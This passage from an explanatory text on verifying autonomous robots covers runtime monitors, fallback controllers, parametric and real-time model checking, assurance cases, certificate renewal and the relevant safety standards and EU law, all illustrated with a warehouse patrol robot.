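where the left side contains every state that the robot could reach before the next check, whatever the complex controller does. If the condition fails, the fallback takes over while the robot is still in *F*. The robot therefore stays safe as long as it starts in *F* and the engineers have calculated both sets correctly. The stopping-distance condition is a rule of this kind, with braking as the fallback.

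Aniculaesei and colleagues describe an earlier robot of this type, which sees only part of its surroundings and doesn't know the obstacles' shapes in advance. Its switching rule guarantees that it never hits a stationary obstacle. Its developers expected to extend this guarantee to passive safety among moving obstacles whose maximum speed is known.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares Simplex monitors with ModelPlex monitors. Both can replace a bad decision, but ModelPlex monitors also check whether the physical world behaves as the model predicts, and they come with a proof of correctness. A monitor that checks only the hall robot's commands would allow a correct braking command without detecting the wet floor.

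### Recovery after a violation

A fallback that stops the robot protects people, but somebody still has to inspect the containers. Engineers who synthesize a controller from assumptions and goals can also prepare it to recover from broken assumptions. Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit have studied this kind of recovery.

Suppose the controller assumes that nobody enters an aisle while the robot is moving in it, and somebody does. The synthesis algorithm has already computed the states from which the robot can still keep its safety rules and reach its goals if the assumptions hold from then on. If the new state is one of these, the engineers can include a move for it in the controller, such as stopping until the person leaves. The robot can then continue its patrol with the same guarantee as before, provided that violations eventually stop.

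If people enter the aisles every few minutes, they keep violating the assumption, and the robot has to drop it. The robot could switch to a weaker assumption, such as "people may enter at any time but leave within ten minutes", and run the algorithm again. But there may be no controller that works under the new assumptions. For example, if somebody may block aisle 3 forever, no controller can guarantee to inspect it, and the people who run the site have to decide whether the robot may skip that aisle.

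A weaker assumption chosen after a few nights of observation may also turn out to be false. The robot also has to wait while the algorithm runs, so its safety depends on where it waits.

### When the fallback fails too

Braking is a fallback that itself assumes the floor provides enough grip. If a monitor detects a wet floor and switches the robot to a braking program that assumes a dry one, the robot may still hit someone.

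This is a serious objection to treating the fallback as a way to avoid all assumptions, but engineers can still use the design to make safety depend on fewer of them. If the fallback's proof assumes braking of only 1 metre per second squared, the monitor switches to the fallback early enough for a wet floor. The complex controller can then use any assumptions about grip, and if they are false the robot loses time instead of hitting people. But the robot has to keep the distance it needs on a wet floor even on nights when the floor is dry.

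A cautious braking value does not help if whatever weakens the braking also disables the monitor. For example, if a puddle makes the floor slippery and also reflects lamps into the camera, hiding a person, the fallback never takes over.

Stopping can also be the wrong response, for example in the escape route or in front of the pallet truck. If the robot stops next to a leaking container, someone may have to enter the contaminated area to fetch it. An aircraft can't stop in the air. In an example from Mitsch and Platzer, an aircraft avoids another by flying in a circle. Their model assumes that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, so the proof doesn't cover cases where its pilot turns.

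Engineers can prepare several fallbacks, such as slowing down, stopping at once or driving to a waiting bay, and have the robot select one whose assumptions still seem to hold. Each fallback needs its own proof, and the selection depends on monitors that may be wrong. The last fallback also relies on some assumptions, and engineers have to accept that the robot has no further protection if those fail.

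A robot can test some assumptions before anyone's safety depends on them. For example, a robot patrolling a hall could brake hard in an empty aisle at the start of each patrol and measure its deceleration. This would reveal a wet floor while nobody is nearby, but only on the stretch tested, and the floor could still get wet later.

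## When must a robot be verified again?

When a monitor or technician reports a change at the site, engineers must decide how much of the verification to repeat. They may need a new proof, an updated number in the old proof, or neither. The same change can affect two certificates for the same robot differently.

### A new proof, a new number or neither

When a requirement must hold on all runs, the engineers don't have to verify anything again if the environment model already allows everything that now happens at the site. If the change affects a quantity that the proof left as a variable, they put in the new value and check whether the robot still meets the condition. They need a new proof if the change alters the robot's program, its list of percepts, the events that can happen or the requirement itself. The table applies these rules to three certificates for the hall robot.

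| Change | Agent's choices | Stopping distance | Chance of completing a patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks moved, same aisles | Neither | Neither | New number if routes get harder |
| Wet floor | Neither | New number | New number if wheels slip |
| Shelves beside the doorways | Neither | Neither | New number |
| Extra aisle with its own doorway | New proof | Neither | New proof |
| People shove the robot | Neither, unless engineers add a percept | New proof | New proof if a shove can end a patrol |
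| New plan in the agent's program | New proof | Neither | New proof if the route changes |

"Neither" does not mean the robot is safe. New lamps would leave all three certificates unchanged, but the engineers would have to remeasure how reliably the camera detects people.

A new number can also require a change to the robot. The stopping-distance theorem holds for any braking value, but on the wet floor someone still has to set the robot to keep 4.0 metres away instead of 2.1.

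### A formula worked out in advance

A probabilistic model checker normally calculates with fixed numbers, so engineers have to run it again whenever an estimate changes. In parametric model checking, they leave the uncertain probabilities as variables, and the tool returns a formula. Suppose the hall robot gets stuck in each of its ten doorways with probability *p*, and then frees itself with probability *r*. It gets through one doorway with probability 1 − *p* + *pr*, so it completes the patrol with probability

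$$\big(1 - p\,(1-r)\big)^{10}$$

If shelves raise *p* to 0.03 and the robot frees itself half the time, the probability that a patrol succeeds is 0.86. The engineers can also use the formula to find how often the robot must free itself. If 80% of patrols must succeed and *p* is 0.03, it must do so at least 27% of the time.

Such formulas can become very large for realistic systems. In *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation*, Fang, Gerasimou and colleagues (2021) tried to derive one for a currency-trading program whose model has only 29 states. The standard tools PRISM and Storm did not finish within an hour. The team's own tool took 4.43 seconds by splitting the model into fragments, deriving a formula for each and combining the results. The combined formulas contain 1,456 arithmetic operations and took 0.002 seconds to evaluate.

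The number of variables affects running time more than the number of states does. In four models of vending machines with about 100 states each, PRISM and Storm were fast when only 1% of the transition probabilities were variables, but neither finished within an hour when 70% or more were. The new tool never took longer than 94 seconds on these models. Its slowest case, a version of the trading program with 65 states, took 26 minutes and produced a formula with about 386,000 operations. None of the systems tested was a robot, and the new tool was slower than PRISM and Storm on the simplest models.

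Requirements with a deadline, such as "the robot docks within an hour", need other methods. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) presents a method that checks such requirements for a range of parameter values at once. Most test cases finished within a second, but for complex ones, preparing the model took most of the time and limited how far the method could scale.

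A formula is valid only while the same transitions remain possible. Suppose a robot keeps trying to get through a door. On each attempt it gets through with probability *a*, gets stuck with probability *b*, and otherwise tries again. Its probability of eventually getting through is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If somebody locks the door and both *a* and *b* become zero, the formula gives 0/0, although the correct probability is 0.

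*Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) therefore recommends precomputed formulas mainly for systems whose structure stays fixed or has few variants. For systems that change often, it suggests statistical model checking, which simulates many runs and counts the successes. This avoids deriving a new formula after each change, but the result is an estimate with a margin of error.

### Verification during operation

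In 2012, Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues argued in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* that critical software should keep verifying its own adaptations as its environment changes. In their approach, software observes the system and its surroundings, updates the probabilities in a model and verifies the requirements again. If a requirement fails, the software looks for a configuration that meets it. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) uses this kind of loop to choose new settings for a multi-sensor underwater vehicle after unexpected changes.

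In the hall, the detour through the loading bay succeeds with probability 0.88, and the route through the ten doorways succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰ if the robot can't free itself. The doorways are the better choice until *p* exceeds 0.0127, so the robot could evaluate the formula every night and take the detour once its estimate of *p* passes that value.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to an underwater robot that searches for a panel and turns its valves. The model has eight unknown probabilities and six states, including one for muddy water and one for catastrophic failure. Engineers derive the formulas before the mission, when time and power are less scarce. During the mission, the robot only substitutes new estimates into them, and it can abort or restart if a requirement no longer holds.

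The team simulated 49 missions to get initial estimates, which put the next mission's probability of success between 0.857 and 0.961. During the fiftieth mission, this range widened for about 100 steps, because a few early observations disagreed with the initial estimates, and then generally narrowed. All 50 missions used the same true probabilities, so the experiment did not test drift. Zhao and colleagues argue that a large body of muddy water would show up as a lasting conflict between old and new data. They also expect several estimates to conflict at once if the sensors fail to detect the mud. They left examples of both cases to later work.

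This approach can handle changes to a model's numbers but not to its structure. Zhao and colleagues kept the same division in their 2023 work on underwater robots, where engineers usually build the model's structure once, before operation, and software then updates the rates. When the structure changes, the robot has to run the model checker again. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe robots in offices and care homes whose control software reran the model checker repeatedly as their map changed.

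The hall robot could evaluate its formula in milliseconds, but it needs months of patrols to get a good estimate of *p*. Until then, the guarantee it calculates will be outdated.

### Plans checked from live lidar data

A robot can avoid relying on an old map by building a new model from what it senses now. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, put a small model checker inside the control program of a wheeled robot. When the lidar detects an obstacle ahead, the program uses the current scan to fill in a model with 15 states, which represent the results of short sequences of turns and straight drives. The model checker then tests the formula

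$$\neg\,\big(\textit{safe}\;\mathsf{U}\;(\textit{safe} \wedge \textit{horizon})\big)$$

The operator U means "until", and *horizon* means that the robot has no known obstacle ahead. The formula is therefore true if no safe sequence of manoeuvres leads to open space. If it is false, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a safe sequence that the robot then follows.

In an earlier project, some of the same researchers used the model checker SPIN with a simulated car. Verification took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and passing messages added about three seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot covers 4.5 metres in that time. The new program avoids both steps and uses less than 400 bytes of memory for model checking. The times in the table come from two five-minute runs in a small enclosed area. All are well within the team's limit of 100 milliseconds.

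| Length of plan | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 6.6 ms | 14.09 ms |
| Three steps | 7.56 ms | 12.15 ms |
| Four steps | 11.49 ms | 21.62 ms |

In a separate test, the robot had to leave a dead end. It had no collisions in 45 runs with the model checker, and three in 45 runs with a simple program that reacts only to the nearest obstacle. This is weak evidence that the model checker is safer, because if the two programs were equally safe, all three collisions would still happen with the simple program about one time in eight. The two comparisons in the enclosed area also favored the model checker, with no collisions against ten for the simple program, which also trapped the robot in a dead end for over a minute each time.

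The robot updates its picture of the obstacles but does not recheck its other assumptions. Chandler and colleagues assume that nothing else moves, that the lidar's errors stay within a bound and that the robot carries out its manoeuvres accurately enough. If a person steps into the planned path, the plan relies on an out-of-date scan. If the shiny film around a wrapped pallet deflects the lidar's rays, the model may treat the pallet as open space, because it counts any direction without a detected obstacle as safe.

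The program also avoids obstacles but doesn't steer towards a destination. When the team tried to add a destination, the results were unreliable. A hall robot would need other software to choose its route, and the engineers would have to verify that software separately.

### Keeping the safety argument up to date

People who approve a robot usually need an assurance case as well as model-checking results. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects claims about the system to the evidence for them. If an engineer repeats a proof but forgets to update the argument, the argument no longer matches the proof. The continuous assurance framework of Abeywickrama and colleagues is meant to prevent this during design, operation and later changes to the system.

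The example is an inspection robot like the Scout mini in a nuclear storage facility. It visits four points in a fixed order, measures radiation and must stay out of forbidden zones. A component called the safety wrapper checks every command. It slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it for retrieval at a higher one, ignoring the operator's commands in both cases. A low battery ends the mission.

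The team modeled the robot's logic in RoboChart, a notation for robot software based on state machines, and checked it with the model checker FDR4. In the published results, the safety wrapper, which has 209 states, never gets stuck and always reacts to the same inputs in the same way. The team built a second model in PRISM for the risks, with a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move. Each successful move also has a 2% chance of a critical radiation reading and an 8% chance of a warning.

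The automatic part is a plugin for the programming environment Eclipse. When an engineer saves the file that contains the PRISM requirements, the plugin runs PRISM, reads the results and rebuilds the argument. Its main claim is that the robot meets the requirements, and a smaller claim for each requirement includes the formula and result.

The engineers still have to link the RoboChart results by hand and add the labels that would connect claims to monitors or record how much work renewing the evidence would take. The plugin as described also reacts only when somebody saves the requirements file, but a change at the site would normally alter the probabilities, which are in the model file.

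An automatic update also can't tell whether a formula expresses what its author meant. The paper describes one requirement as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. With shorter names, the printed formula is

$$P_{\ge 1}\,\big(\Diamond\,(\textit{warning} \wedge \textit{slow\_mode})\big)$$

This means that a warning and the slower mode are certain to occur together at some point. It is false in the printed model because about 63% of missions succeed without any raised radiation reading.

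Another problem with the printed model is that PRISM picks at random between the navigation software and the safety wrapper when both can act, so after a critical reading the robot is as likely to drive on to the next point as to stop. If it drives on, a harmless reading there can replace the critical one. The RoboChart model has its own requirement for reactions to radiation, but the plugin doesn't compare the two models.

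Abeywickrama and colleagues did not demonstrate the parts of the framework that matter most after a change. In their plan, monitors would reopen a claim when an assumption fails. Engineers would then classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, repeat the easy checks automatically and review the difficult ones by hand. The team left the monitors and most of the tools for these steps to future work. The scenario is illustrative, and the paper reports no trial on a real robot or measurement of how much work the plugin saves.

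### Who may renew a certificate?

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a robot check whether it is still within the bounds under which it was certified. Despite the title, the robot does not certify itself again. To make the check, it needs descriptions of its own components and of the limits in its safety case.

The proposal's example is an unmanned aircraft that must send its status to the ground at least once a second. If its antenna is damaged, the aircraft can deduce that it may no longer meet this requirement. It can then check whether the antenna can still send data, look for another way to communicate, or make an emergency landing. The proposal describes a design but does not test it. At first, engineers would have to write the monitors by hand because safety cases are long, informal documents.

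Leahy and colleagues eventually want a robot to assess how far a change has weakened its original verification, and perhaps to run new tests or simulations and update the verification. Someone would also have to verify the software that does this.

Checking a proof and approving a robot are different tasks. Fisher and colleagues define certification as a decision by an independent body that a system complies with the regulations. They stress that this is a legal judgement that the risk is acceptable, not that the robot is safe. A robot can evaluate a formula, but it has no authority to decide that the people around it should accept a higher risk.

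One solution is for the independent body to approve a renewal procedure in advance. For the hall robot, it could approve the formula, the method of estimating *p*, a limit of 0.022 and a rule that above that limit the robot stops patrolling and calls a technician. The original approval would then cover any update within the limit. A new doorway, a new percept or a higher limit would need a new decision.

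The approval should also treat cautious and permissive updates differently. It could let the robot tighten its own braking bound, since a mistake would usually only cause a delay, but require a person to confirm any loosening. This rule would not help with glare from the new lamps, because nothing would prompt the robot to become more cautious if it doesn't detect people.

### What standards and law require

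In 2018, Fisher and colleagues wrote that standards and regulators generally ignored autonomy. Several texts now address it, but the most detailed ones were written mainly for road vehicles.

ISO 34503, published in 2023, specifies how to describe an automated vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate. It sorts these conditions into scenery (such as road layout and surface), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). Engineers could use the same headings for the floors, lamps and people in a hall. The standard helps them notice when a site no longer matches its description, but it doesn't specify which proofs they have to repeat.

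ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as when a sensor works as designed but cannot cope with glare. It requires manufacturers to plan before release how they will monitor vehicles in use, assess newly discovered risks and respond to them. The hall needs something similar, but this standard applies to road vehicles.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for autonomous products that operate without human supervision. The developer must maintain the safety case throughout the product's life, measure whether its claims still hold in use and review it after changes. The standard focuses on vehicles, but its principles could apply to other machines. All three standards are voluntary unless a law, an authority or a contract requires them.

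In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles on AI at nuclear sites. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, these call for oversight throughout a system's life, including detecting drift, and for safety documents that are updated as the system changes. The principles are non-binding guidance.

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is binding and covers most robots sold for use on sites in the EU. It is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation excludes machinery for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety, so some inspection robots may not be covered.

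Under the regulation, a substantial modification is a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in service that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require certain further protective measures, such as a new protective device that involves changing the safety control system. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine or part, including the duty to reassess whether it complies.

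A software update that the manufacturer did not plan could meet this definition, but new lamps or moved racks do not, because they change the hall rather than the robot. An update procedure that the manufacturer planned and assessed in advance would not normally meet it either, which is another reason to define the permitted range of *p* before the robot goes into service.

Stricter rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour". If a safety function relies on machine learning and can evolve in this way, an independent body must assess it before sale. The risk assessment must cover any evolution the manufacturer can foresee, and the machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules, including those the machine makes while learning, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. This seems to rule out a robot that relaxes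 its own braking bound beyond what the manufacturer assessed. It is less clear whether a robot that only re-estimates one probability counts as self-evolving.

When the hall itself changes, the employer has the main duty to respond. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to adjust their safety measures to changing circumstances, and a 2009 EU directive requires special inspections of work equipment after events such as accidents or natural phenomena that could make it unsafe. The employer will probably know about the leaking roof and the new lamps, but may never have seen the robot's proof. Unless the manufacturer's instructions list the proof's assumptions in terms that site staff can check, nobody may realise that a new lamp is a reason to test the camera again.
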